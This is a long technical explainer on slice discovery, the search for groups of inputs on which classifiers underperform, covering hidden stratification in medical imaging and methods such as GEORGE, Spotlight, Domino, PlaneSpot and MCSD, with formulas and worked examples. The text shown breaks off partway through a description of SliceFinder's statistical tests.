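# Slice discovery: finding the groups of inputs on which classifiers fail, and what its record predicts for language models

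## What a slice is and how an average hides it

A slice is a group of data points that share an attribute a person could name, such as "photographs of vintage cars" or "X-rays without a chest drain". Some researchers call slices subgroups, subpopulations or strata. An error slice is a slice on which a machine learning model does clearly worse than on the rest of the data, and slice discovery is the search for error slices. The models are mostly classifiers, which assign each input (a photograph, an X-ray, a sentence, a row of a table) to one of a fixed set of classes. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that takes a trained model and labeled data and returns candidate error slices, without anyone specifying beforehand which attributes matter.

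Slice discovery is needed because overall accuracy can hide failures on small groups of inputs. Suppose a team tests a classifier on 10,000 images, 100 of which belong to a rare slice. The classifier gets 30% of the rare images wrong and 10% of the other 9,900. That makes 30 errors inside the slice and 990 outside it, for an overall accuracy of 89.8%. If the classifier handled the rare slice as well as everything else, its accuracy would be 90%. The failure therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of an accuracy score on 10,000 images (about 0.3 points). Even a classifier that got all 100 rare images wrong would still score 89.1%.

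In general, a slice that makes up a share *p* of the data raises the overall error rate above the rate on the remaining data by *p* × (error inside − error outside). When *p* is small, even a large gap barely changes the overall rate. Reading the mistakes by hand does not help much either. The slice in the example supplies about 3% of the errors, so a random sample of 100 errors will include about three from it, with nothing to show that the three belong together.

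Developers normally measure accuracy on held-out data, which are examples they keep out of training. This helps detect a model that has merely memorized its training examples, but held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a slice that is rare in one is rare in the other. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) warned in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that held-out results can be falsely reassuring for this reason. They added that serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones, so the small group that the average hides may be the one in which mistakes do the most harm.

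Their best-known example concerns collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. When a radiologist reviewed the errors of a common chest X-ray classifier, he noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The classifier relied on the drain, which is a sign that someone has already diagnosed and treated the patient. It did much worse on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening and who would benefit most from a prompt diagnosis. The overall score did not reveal this, because most of the collapsed lungs in the test images had drains.

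### Why models fail on particular slices

The link between drains and collapsed lungs is a spurious correlation, in which an incidental feature is associated with the label in the training data but is not a reliable sign of it. Spurious correlations are one of three usual causes of error slices. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) surveyed published failures and sorted them by whether the slice was rare, involved a spurious correlation or had unreliable labels.

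Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong it is, over all the training examples. A subclass that makes up one in a hundred examples has little effect on that average, so the model may never learn to handle it. The survey includes speech recognition systems that did worse for African American speakers, a disparity that researchers traced to the makeup of the training corpus. It also includes object recognition systems that did worse on household items from low-income communities.

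Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested the effect in the 2020 version of their study. They trained a model on only the broad labels of CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 60,000 small images in 20 broad classes, each made up of five subclasses. When they removed three quarters of the dolphin images from the training set, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on the whole marine mammal class, which also includes four other subclasses, fell only from 69% to 65%.

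Spurious correlations produce errors where the incidental feature and the label disagree. A model that associates chest drains with collapsed lungs tends to miss collapsed lungs without a drain and to flag healthy lungs with one. Something similar can happen with skin cancer. Dermatologists mark suspicious lesions with a violet surgical pen, so models trained on their photographs can learn to treat the ink as a sign of melanoma and then do worse on unmarked lesions.

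A model can avoid this shortcut. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial chest X-ray model trained to detect 124 findings, including chest drains. The model detected collapsed lungs about as well in patients without drains as in the full test set of 2,557 X-ray studies. Its performance dropped most for patients who were not upright, though the drop stayed within the margin the team had set in advance. Position was the only characteristic in the comparison that the training labels did not cover. These results suggest that fuller labels help, but the test images came from the same population as the training images, and the corresponding author worked for the company that makes the model.

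The remaining cause is bad labels, which often cluster in particular groups of inputs. Annotators may disagree about an ambiguous category, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich. A labeling rule may work only on images from one type of scanner, or people may be labeling street signs from another country. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, giving a random wrong label to a quarter of the mountain images cut accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on the broad class containing them fell by five points.

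Mislabeled slices also complicate the search. If the held-out labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the training labels, a model that reproduces those mistakes is scored as correct, and no method that counts disagreements between predictions and labels will detect the errors.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also list a cause that the three-way scheme leaves out, that some subclasses are harder to tell apart. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images of every subclass, yet the worst subclass could trail its broad class by more than 30 points. To check whether this was luck, the team shuffled the subclass labels within each broad class. The variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so chance explains only about a third of the original variance.

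### The formal problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues also gave the search a formal statement, which much of the later discussion builds on. Each example has an input X (say, an X-ray) and a label Y (collapsed lung or not). It also has a list S of zeros and ones recording which slices it belongs to. In the chest X-ray case S has two entries, one for "healthy lungs with a drain" and one for "collapsed lung without a drain". A model *h* shows degraded performance on a slice if

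E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε

Here ℓ is a performance score such as accuracy, E means the average, and ε is a margin that depends on the application. When ℓ is accuracy, the error rate inside the slice must exceed the rate outside it by more than ε. Eyuboglu and colleagues used accuracy and set ε to 10 percentage points. The slice in the 10,000-image example qualifies, with 70% accuracy inside and 90% outside. A slice with 19% error against 10% elsewhere would not, even though the model errs there almost twice as often. The number of error slices a model has therefore depends partly on the choice of ε.

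The size of the gap also depends on what the slice is compared with. The formula compares a slice with everything outside it, whereas Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a blog post on the same work, compares it with the model's overall performance. The choice hardly matters for a tiny slice. In the example, the gap is 20 points by the first measure and 19.8 by the second. But for a slice that makes up half the data, the gap to the overall average is half the gap to the rest.

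The inputs to the problem are the trained classifier and *n* labeled examples. The problem is hard because the inputs don't include the list S. The output is a set of slicing functions, each of which takes an input and its label and returns 1 (in the group) or 0 (outside it). Eyuboglu and colleagues count the output as a success if, for every true slice, at least one returned group has a share of members from that slice above some threshold β.

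This criterion is lenient in that ten images from the rare slice of 100 would satisfy it perfectly while covering only a tenth of the slice. The statement also assumes that the model has error slices. A real user does not know whether it does, and a method that always returns a fixed number of groups will return them even for a model with no error slices.

### Underperformance and coherence

To be useful, a group must be one on which the model underperforms, and it must be coherent, meaning that its members share one attribute a person could describe. It is easy to find groups that meet only one of these conditions.

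Underperformance alone is not enough to identify a slice. In the worked example, a method could return all 1,020 misclassified images as a single group, which would have the highest possible error rate, 100%. But only 30 of the images, or 2.9%, belong to the rare slice, and the engineer would learn only that the model makes mistakes. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection to evaluations that measure only the error rate of the returned groups, since a random sample of misclassified images would score well on them.

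Finding a group that is only coherent is just as easy. Anyone can sort photographs into those taken by day and those taken at night, but the model may be equally accurate on both.

The formula above covers underperformance but has no term for coherence. Eyuboglu and colleagues treat coherence as an assumption, that each true slice captures a concept "that would be familiar to a domain expert". Someone therefore has to look at a returned group to judge whether it is coherent, unless the experimenters already know which slice they are looking for.

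A slice needs a description because people act on it. The Stanford AI Lab post reports that Domino, the method Eyuboglu and colleagues built, found two groups of images on which a standard image classifier was weak at recognizing cars: photographs taken from inside a car and photographs of race cars. A broadcaster that covers Formula 1 would want to fix the errors on race cars, while a company that builds self-driving cars might reasonably ignore the errors on interiors. Neither could make that decision from a set of misclassified pictures with no description.

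A group can be coherent and have a high error rate and still mislead. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that is 90% accurate on images of zebras with people. A method built to find high-error images might return only the 10% that the classifier got wrong. Every image in that group shows a zebra with a person, and the classifier's accuracy on the group is zero, so a reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the classifier cannot handle zebras with people. To catch this mistake, one can gather images that fit the description without regard to the classifier's answers and measure the error rate on those.

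### From known groups to automated search

Epidemiologists knew before modern machine learning that the accuracy of a diagnostic test can vary between groups of patients, which they call a spectrum effect. Early work in machine learning mostly checked groups that auditors had chosen in advance.

The most influential of these audits, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Their overall error rates ranged from 6.3% to 12.1%, but the rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%, while those for lighter-skinned men never exceeded 0.8%. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test faces, yet the average still hid the failures on this slice because nobody had published the breakdown.

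To get the breakdown, Buolamwini and Gebru had to assemble photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries, because existing face collections were about 80% to 86% lighter-skinned and had no skin-type labels. A dermatologist provided the definitive skin-type labels. The researchers could do this because they already suspected that skin type and gender mattered. This kind of audit cannot reveal failures in groups that no one has thought to check.

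Oakden-Rayner and colleagues gave that second problem its usual name, hidden stratification, in 2019. They described three ways to look for it. Experts can list and label the relevant subclasses ahead of time, which is slow and misses any subclass they don't list. A person can look for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the chest drain problem was found, but a reviewer may overlook a pattern or never see a rare one. An algorithm can also propose groups for a person to inspect. They tried a simple version of this last method, with mixed results.

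The first approach has since entered practical guidance. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to evaluate each relevant subset separately, and calls this an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. It also notes that developers can do this only if they have the metadata needed to identify the subsets.

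Automated search began with tables, where it was easiest because each row already has named columns. An algorithm can try out conditions such as "nationality = Peruvian" and check the error rate for each. Images, audio and free text have no columns, so researchers turned to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent inputs, arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. Clustering, or sorting points into groups of near neighbors, can then produce candidate slices that nobody has named, and the method looks for clusters with many errors. Methods of this type, including GEORGE (2020), Spotlight (2021) and Domino (2022), differ mainly in which embedding they use and how they form the groups.

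*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) returned to the original example, applying slice discovery to classifiers for collapsed lungs on two X-ray datasets. The weak groups pointed to chest drains, which appeared to explain most of the gap in the classifiers' performance between male and female patients.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes medical imaging systems that still do well on average but fail on meaningful subsets, which the available metadata may not identify. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises an objection to clustering embeddings as the remedy. Training pushes a deep network to disregard variation irrelevant to its task, such as differences in how a machine acquired an image. If such a difference causes the errors, the network's embedding may have discarded the information needed to distinguish the failing images.

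## Finding slices by clustering embeddings

Most slice discovery methods for images, audio and text follow the same steps. They first run every held-out example through a neural network and record the resulting embedding. Many use the classifier under test and take the activations of its last hidden layer, the numbers from which it computes its answer (512 of them in ResNet-18, a small and widely used image classifier). Others use a separate network. Some methods then compress each embedding to fewer numbers, since clustering tends to be easier in fewer dimensions. Next, they group the examples, taking the classifier's errors into account either during grouping or afterwards. Finally, they rank the groups so that a person can inspect the worst ones.

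The pipeline works only if the embedding separates the failing examples from the rest, and training may have removed the information needed to separate them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GEORGE, gives a reason to expect that some of this information survives. If a classifier's features had the same distribution for two subclasses of one class, it would be equally accurate on both, because its prediction is a fixed function of those features. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the features differ, and the larger the gap, the easier it is to tell the subclasses apart.

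However, the subclasses may differ only in how far they lie across the decision boundary, the line between one predicted class and another. The embedding then separates mistakes from correct answers but contains no information about what the mistakes have in common.

### Predicting where the classifier goes wrong

One approach is to train a second, much simpler model to predict the classifier's mistakes. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, did this with a small set of labeled examples and a classifier that they could query but did not need to look inside. For each example they computed the residual f(x) − y(x), where f(x) is the probability the classifier gives to label 1 and y(x) is the true label, 0 or 1. A residual of −0.9 means that the classifier gave a probability of only 10% to a label that was correct. They call a classifier multiaccurate if no function c in a chosen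 family of simple functions correlates with the residual by more than a small amount α:

E[c(x) · (f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α

If c equals 1 on a subgroup and 0 elsewhere, the left side is the subgroup's average residual multiplied by its share of the data. For a subgroup that makes up 1% of the data and has predictions that are 0.3 too high on average, the left side is only 0.003, so the test detects the error only if α is below that. The family also includes −c, which detects predictions that are too low.

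Kim and colleagues search for such functions in rounds. In each round, they fit an "auditor" separately to all the examples, to those the classifier assigns to class 0, and to those it assigns to class 1. The auditor is either ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) or a shallow decision tree. They keep the fit that correlates most strongly with the residual. If the correlation is no more than α, the search stops. Otherwise they correct the classifier on the examples the fit covers, multiplying its predictions by e^(−η·h(x)) and rescaling them, where h(x) is the auditor's score and η sets the size of the correction. The correction weakens the error pattern the auditor just found, so the next round can pick up a different one.

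For images, the auditor predicts 1/(1 − f(x) − y(x)), the rate at which the classifier's loss changes with its prediction, which grows faster than the residual. When the label is 1, this rate is −10 if the classifier gave that label a probability of 0.1 and about −1.1 if it gave a probability of 0.9, so confident mistakes dominate the fit.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a classifier trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs to label faces as male or female. They audited it with 855 of the parliamentary photographs from *Gender Shades* and tested it on the other 415. The classifier was initially wrong on 39.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. The auditor received no information about skin type or gender, yet in the first round it gave its highest scores to photographs of women and scores close to zero to several men in suits. After one correction,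 the highest-scoring photographs were all of darker-skinned women. This pattern is illustrated with only a handful of pictures, but the corrected classifier's error rates support it. After five rounds, the rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 12.5%.

A ridge regression score rises steadily in one direction through the embedding space, so it can detect that errors become more common toward one side but cannot isolate a small cluster of errors in the middle.

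A decision tree can isolate a narrower region. Barlow, the method in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), fits one to the features of a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool a classifier. Features learned this way tend to correspond to things a person can see. The tree splits the images by whether a feature exceeds a threshold, choosing splits that separate the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers. Each leaf, or end point, of the tree is a candidate slice. Barlow scores the leaves and shows the user the highest-scoring one.

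In many of the published examples, the tree has only one split, so a single feature defines the leaf. The user sees the images that activate this feature most strongly, heatmaps over them, versions of them altered to strengthen the feature, and a random sample of the failures in the leaf. The user also sees the leaf's error rate and its error coverage, which is the share of all the classifier's errors that fall in the leaf. If a leaf contained exactly the 100 rare images from the earlier 10,000-image example, its error rate would be 30%, compared with 10.2% overall, and its error coverage would be 2.9%.

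Barlow searched for these failures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. It used the classifier's training images because they far outnumber the validation images and so offer more failures to analyze. Plumb and colleagues later ran Barlow and its rivals on held-out images, because they considered errors there more representative of errors after release.

### Clustering first and checking for errors afterwards

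GEORGE forms its groups mostly without using the classifier's errors. It takes a classifier trained in the ordinary way on broad labels and extracts the features from its last hidden layer. It then compresses them with UMAP, which maps points into a few dimensions while trying to keep near neighbors together, and clusters each class separately. The classifier's accuracy on each cluster estimates its accuracy on unlabeled subclasses.

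Sohoni and colleagues first tried standard clustering algorithms, but these often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. This matters because rare subclasses on which a classifier fails often form small clusters. Their method, GEORGE, therefore over-clusters, dividing the data into more groups than seem necessary. It selects an initial number of clusters with a silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It then clusters the data more finely and keeps the small clusters that the first pass missed, unless they look spurious.

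The resulting clusters captured most of the failing subclass, but usually many other inputs too. In the Waterbirds benchmark, 95% of land birds appear against land and 95% of water birds against water, so classifiers tend to rely on the background. Sohoni and colleagues report that one cluster contained 91% of the water birds pictured on land. These birds made up 19% of the cluster, almost four times their 5% share of all water birds, but a person looking through it would still see mostly water birds on water. The result was similar for blond men in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where one cluster contained 88% of the blond men but they made up only 14% of it.

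Even impure clusters improve the estimate of a classifier's accuracy on its worst subclass. On Waterbirds, a standard classifier had 97.3% overall accuracy. Its accuracy on the worst cluster was 76.8%, which was still too high but much closer to the true worst-subclass accuracy of 63.3%.

GEORGE also found a subclass that the team had not been looking for. About half of the benign images in a skin cancer dataset contain a brightly colored patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of trials, GEORGE divided the benign images without a patch into separate clusters. In one of these, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that doctors had found hard to diagnose by eye and had biopsied, compared with under 7% in each of the other clusters. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random malignant image above a random benign one, was 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the benign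 images were limited to those biopsied.

### Searching for one region of high loss

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, point out that GEORGE can only split existing classes, so it cannot find a failure that involves several of them. They also note that its running time grows faster than the size of the dataset. Their own method, Spotlight, avoids dividing up the whole dataset. It moves a single region through the embedding space until the region covers a set of examples with a high average loss.

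The region has a center μ and a precision τ, which sets how narrow it is. An example with embedding xᵢ receives the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

The weight is 1 at the center and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/√τ. Later papers describe this weighting as Gaussian, but the formula is a parabola cut off at zero, so examples outside the region have no influence at all. If ℓᵢ is the classifier's loss on example i, Spotlight looks for the μ and τ that

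maximize Σᵢ (kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ) · ℓᵢ, subject to Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ S

Spotlight maximizes the weighted average loss over a region, subject to a minimum total weight S. Without that minimum, the best region would be a tiny one around the single example with the highest loss. The search begins with a region that covers the whole dataset and adjusts it over 5,000 small steps, while a penalty for falling below the minimum weight gradually tightens. Each search took less than a minute on one graphics processor. To find another region, the method reduces the loss of each example in proportion to its weight in the previous region and runs the search again.

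The choice of S largely determines what Spotlight can find. d'Eon and colleagues tried values from 0.1% to 10% of the dataset. The smallest regions were too selective to show a common theme and the largest were too inclusive, so they settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. In the 10,000-image example, a 2% minimum means a total weight of at least 200. The rare slice has only 100 images and no image can have a weight above 1, so at least half of the weight must fall on images outside the slice.

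Requiring the examples to lie close together makes a difference, as an experiment with Amazon reviews shows. The classifier predicted whether each review was positive or negative. The individual reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabeled, such as complaints with four- or five-star ratings. The first region that Spotlight returned consisted largely of reviews in Spanish, which the classifier, trained only on English, consistently called negative. On ImageNet, Spotlight returned regions containing various tools or various breeds of dog, which are related classes that the classifier confused with one another. GEORGE could not have returned these regions because it clusters each class separately.

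### Clustering the inputs and the errors together

Spotlight uses only the loss, which can be the same for a false positive (a wrong "yes") and a false negative (a wrong "no"). Domino distinguishes them by modeling the true label and the classifier's prediction separately. It uses embeddings from a network such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to give a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings. If the embedding has more than about 256 numbers, Domino first reduces it to 128 using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

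Domino then fits a mixture model, a statistical model that treats the data as coming from several overlapping clusters and estimates each example's share in each cluster. Each slice j has a share of the data P(Sⱼ), a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of embeddings with its own mean and spread, a set of probabilities for the true label and another set for the prediction. The model assumes that, within a slice, the embedding, the label and the prediction are independent of one another. Fitting it means finding the values that maximize

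Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ is its label, and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction. The exponent γ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding. When γ is 0, only the embedding matters.

Suppose, for example, that the embedding is a single number and that a false negative, with label 1 and prediction 0, has embedding 0. There are two slices of equal size, A with mean 0 and B with mean 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. In each slice, 90% of examples have label 1. The classifier predicts 0 for 10% of the examples in A and 90% of those in B, so A consists mostly of correct predictions and B mostly of false negatives.

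| | Slice A | Slice B |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the embedding at 0 | 0.399 | 0.242 |
| Probability of label 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of prediction 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of the point when γ = 0 | 62% | 38% |
| Share of the point when γ = 1 | 15% | 85% |

When γ is 0, A gets the larger share because the point lies at A's center. When γ is 1, the three numbers in each column multiply to 0.036 for A and 0.196 for B, so B gets 85% of the point. The prediction alone causes this change, because the label is equally likely in both slices. B's share overtakes A's at a γ of about 0.23.

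Raising γ therefore fills B with mistakes from farther away in the embedding space, which increases B's error rate but makes its members less alike. With γ at 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used in their experiments, a false negative at the center of A would be assigned mostly to B unless the two slices were more than 6.6 standard deviations apart. They advise lowering γ if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the classifier does not underperform on them.

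A γ of 10 is less extreme than the example suggests, because real embeddings have many dimensions and each one adds evidence about position. If A and B were one standard deviation apart in each of 128 dimensions, γ would have to exceed 29 before the point was assigned mostly to B. This may be why Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues set the weights on the label and the prediction to 20 in one demonstration and 40 in another in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*. The right γ depends on the embedding, and a user has no known slices to tune it on.

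Domino fits the mixture model by expectation-maximization, which alternates between computing each slice's share of every example, as in the table, and using those shares to re-estimate the slice's size, mean, spread, and label and prediction probabilities. The result can depend on where the procedure starts. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried starting from clusters of embeddings, but the resulting slices mixed outcomes such as false positives and true positives. They therefore start each slice almost entirely within one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts how often each true label receives each prediction. Two classes give four cells, so with 25 slices every cell gets at least six starting slices.

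The fitted model includes slices on which the classifier does well, so Domino ranks slices by how far the label probabilities differ from the prediction probabilities, adding up the absolute differences over the classes. In the example, A scores 0, because its labels and its predictions are each 1 in 90% of cases, and B scores 1.6. This ranking would fail on a slice that was half false positives and half false negatives. Labels and predictions would each be 1 in half of the cases, so the slice would score 0 even though the classifier got every example wrong. Domino makes such mixed slices less likely by starting the fit from the cells of the confusion matrix.

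Finally, Domino picks a phrase to describe each slice, which it can do because CLIP places images and text in the same embedding space. The steps are as follows:

1. Compile a list of candidate phrases. For celebrity faces, Eyuboglu and colleagues had a language model fill in the blanks in 30 templates such as "a photo of a … woman" and kept the 10,000 most plausible results out of 100,000. For ImageNet they used "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most common words in English Wikipedia. For X-rays they drew on physicians' reports.
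2. Average the embeddings of the images in the slice, weighted by their share in it.
3. Subtract the average embedding of the most common class in the slice. Without this step, the best phrase for a slice of misclassified cars would often just be "a photo of a car".
4. Compute the dot product of the result with the embedding of every phrase, which measures how well they match, and return the phrase with the highest value.

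Domino can return only phrases from the list, and it returns one for every slice, whether or not the slice is coherent. In the tutorial, Eyuboglu and colleagues applied it to a classifier that had made 155 mistakes in recognizing cars among 50,000 images. It found slices of car interiors, race cars, off-road driving, vintage trucks and police vehicles. The images in a sixth slice had nothing apparent in common.

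Plumb and colleagues' PlaneSpot also fits a mixture model, but to only three numbers per image. Working on one class at a time, it compresses the classifier's own features to two dimensions with scvis, a tool from biology. The third number is the classifier's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a weight w. Since every image in the class has the same label, low confidence marks an error. The weight plays a similar role to γ, since a larger w makes images with similar confidence more likely to fall into the same cluster.

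Reducing each embedding to two dimensions helps the clustering pick up errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that attaching the loss to each embedding and running a standard clustering algorithm often failed to find error slices, probably because the many other dimensions outweighed the loss. In PlaneSpot, the confidence is one of only three coordinates, so it has more influence. But two dimensions may not be enough to keep every slice separate. In their own tests, Plumb and colleagues found that PlaneSpot matched or beat competing methods in most settings.

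PlaneSpot chooses the number of clusters in its mixture model with the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a close fit to the data and penalizes each additional parameter. It then ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, which favors large clusters. The rare slice of 100 images with 30 errors would score 0.3 × 30 = 9, while a cluster of 1,000 images with an ordinary error rate of 10% would score 0.1 × 100 = 10 and rank higher. The confidence coordinate pulls mistakes into their own clusters, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

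### Choosing the embedding

The table below compares the six methods.

| Method | Source of the embedding | Compression | Grouping | Use of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | Separate network trained to reconstruct images | None | Linear model or shallow tree | Fits the residual |
| Barlow | Separate, adversarially robust network | None | Decision tree | Fits the errors |
| GEORGE | The classifier itself | UMAP | Clusters within each class | Compares clusters afterwards |
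| Spotlight | The classifier itself | None | One movable region | Maximizes average loss |
| Domino | Network trained on paired inputs and text | Principal components | Mixture model | Models label and prediction |
| PlaneSpot | The classifier itself | scvis, to two dimensions | Mixture model within each class | Adds confidence as a coordinate |

Several teams compared embeddings while keeping the rest of the method fixed. Kim and colleagues ran their auditor on features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, and on features from two layers of the face classifier. On the parliamentary photographs, the corrected classifier's error rate for darker-skinned women was 12.5% when the auditor used the autoencoder, compared with 13.6% and 17.0% when it used the classifier's layers. They suggest that a network trained only to predict gender may retain less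 information about skin color. The differences were smaller on another set of faces.

Sohoni and colleagues found a much larger effect in CelebA. When they replaced the classifier's features with those of BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, blond men made up 93% of the best-matching cluster instead of 14%, though the cluster contained only 68% of the blond men instead of 88%. But on their other datasets, including Waterbirds, the full GEORGE procedure, which also retrains the classifier, worked better with the classifier's own features.

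The cause of the failure may explain part of this pattern. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that a classifier's own features did about as well as CLIP's only when the planted failure came from a spurious correlation. A classifier that relies on the background has to represent it, but one that has seen few blond men may never have learned to distinguish them. GEORGE is an exception, since it worked better with the classifier's own features on a dataset of handwritten digits where the failing subclass was simply rare, though this may be because a network pretrained on ordinary images represents digits poorly. A user who doesn't yet know why a classifier fails can't choose an embedding on this basis, which is a reason to run the search with more than one.

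*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) uses a different measure of similarity between examples, based on influence functions. These functions estimate how much a single training example affected a model's loss on a given test example, and researchers had used them to explain individual predictions. The paper's method, InfEmbed, gives each test example an embedding based on these influences and clusters the embeddings. Two X-rays that look quite different can land in the same group if the same training images influenced the classifier's answers on both.

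Earlier researchers had defined influence embeddings to look up influential training examples quickly, but those embeddings had more dimensions than the model had parameters, which made them unsuitable for clustering. InfEmbed's developers believe it is the first slice discovery method based on influence functions. Grouping errors by their likely origin could help someone fix the training data. But estimating influence requires access to the training data and the model's parameters, whereas Domino needs only the model's predictions. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that examples with a common origin share an attribute that a person could name.

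### Optimizing coherence directly

All of these methods pursue coherence indirectly, by assuming that points close together have something in common. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) measures coherence with a number that an algorithm can maximize. The method links each example to its *k* nearest neighbors in the embedding space. The manifold compactness of a group is the average number of links from a member to other members. If *k* is 10 and an average of six of each member's nearest neighbors are also in the group, the compactness is 6. With the same *k*, the compactness of 100 images drawn at random from 10,000 would be about 0.1.

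To check that compactness tracks meaning, Yu and colleagues computed it for groups whose attributes they knew. A narrower group, such as blond men, should score as more coherent than a broader one, such as all blond people. In CelebA, compactness increased whenever the group got narrower. Variance, the usual measure of a group's spread, sometimes increased when it should have decreased, as it did from all blond people to blond men.

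Their algorithm, MCSD, gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves

maximize Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbors of example i and 0 otherwise. The first sum rewards high loss, the second rewards compactness, and λ sets the balance between them, much as γ does in Domino. The group can include at most a share α of the *n* examples. A standard optimization program finds the weights, and the examples with the largest weights form the slice. To find another slice, MCSD removes the first from the data and repeats the search.

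Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with three earlier methods in 886 settings with planted slices, taken from a public benchmark by Domino's developers. They report precision-at-10, the share of a returned group's ten top-ranked members that belong to the planted slice.

| Method | Spurious correlation | Rare subclass | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
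| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |

MCSD also had the highest compactness, but this is weak evidence in its favor because compactness is part of what it maximizes. Precision-at-10 is a fairer test because it depends on slice labels, which MCSD does not optimize for. PlaneSpot came last here, although it did well in the tests that Plumb and colleagues ran. In both cases, the team that built the winning method also ran the comparison. Plumb and colleagues found that the performance of many of these methods depended significantly on their settings, so neither ranking is conclusive.

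MCSD needs only a loss for each example, so it also works on tasks other than classification. Yu and colleagues applied it to a system that detects objects in driving scenes. MCSD returned a slice of pedestrians who were all in night scenes. The system's average precision, a standard accuracy score for object detection, was 53.8% on this slice, against 71.4% for pedestrians overall. MCSD's slice of traffic lights also consisted of night scenes, but Spotlight found a less compact group of traffic lights on which the system did even worse (46.3%, against 57.3% on MCSD's slice).

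On chest X-rays, MCSD's slice of ill patients contained only frontal views and its slice of healthy patients only side views. The classifier's accuracy was 31.5% on the frontal slice, against 45.5% for all ill patients, and 63.3% on the side-view slice, against 91.0% for all healthy patients. As with the zebras, these figures apply to the returned groups, not to all frontal or side views. The angle of an X-ray is one of its most visible features and probably strongly affects which images are neighbors in the embedding. A compact group may therefore share an obvious attribute that has little to do with why the classifier fails.

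## Searching every subgroup, and the limits theory sets

In a table, a search for error slices can test the named columns one at a time and then in combination. Ghosh, Xie and Kuznetsov (2024), in *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data*, call this straightforward if an existing column causes the errors. In a bank's marketing records, for example, one can compare the error rate for each occupation with the overall rate for the same class. The column values also describe each slice, as in "occupation = student", so nobody has to guess what its members share.

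The search cannot find a failure if no column records its cause. It also has to cover a huge number of combinations, many of which will look bad by chance.

### SliceFinder

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced SliceFinder, which looks for slices that are large, easy to describe and on which the model does clearly worse than on the rest of the data. Each slice is defined by conditions joined by "and", such as "country = Germany and sex = male". SliceFinder first cuts numeric columns into ranges, so that age becomes 20 to 29, 30 to 39 and so on.

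It then compares the model's average loss on a slice with its average loss on all the other rows, using two measures. One is the effect size:

φ = √2 × (ℓ_S − ℓ_R) / √(σ_S² + σ_R²)

Here ℓ_S and ℓ_R are the average losses on the slice and on the remaining rows, and σ_S² and σ_R² are the variances of the individual losses. An effect size of 1 means that the averages differ by about one standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The other measure is Welch's t-test, which checks whether the gap could easily be due to chance:

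t = (ℓ_S − ℓ_R) / √(σ_S²/|S| + σ_R²/|R|)

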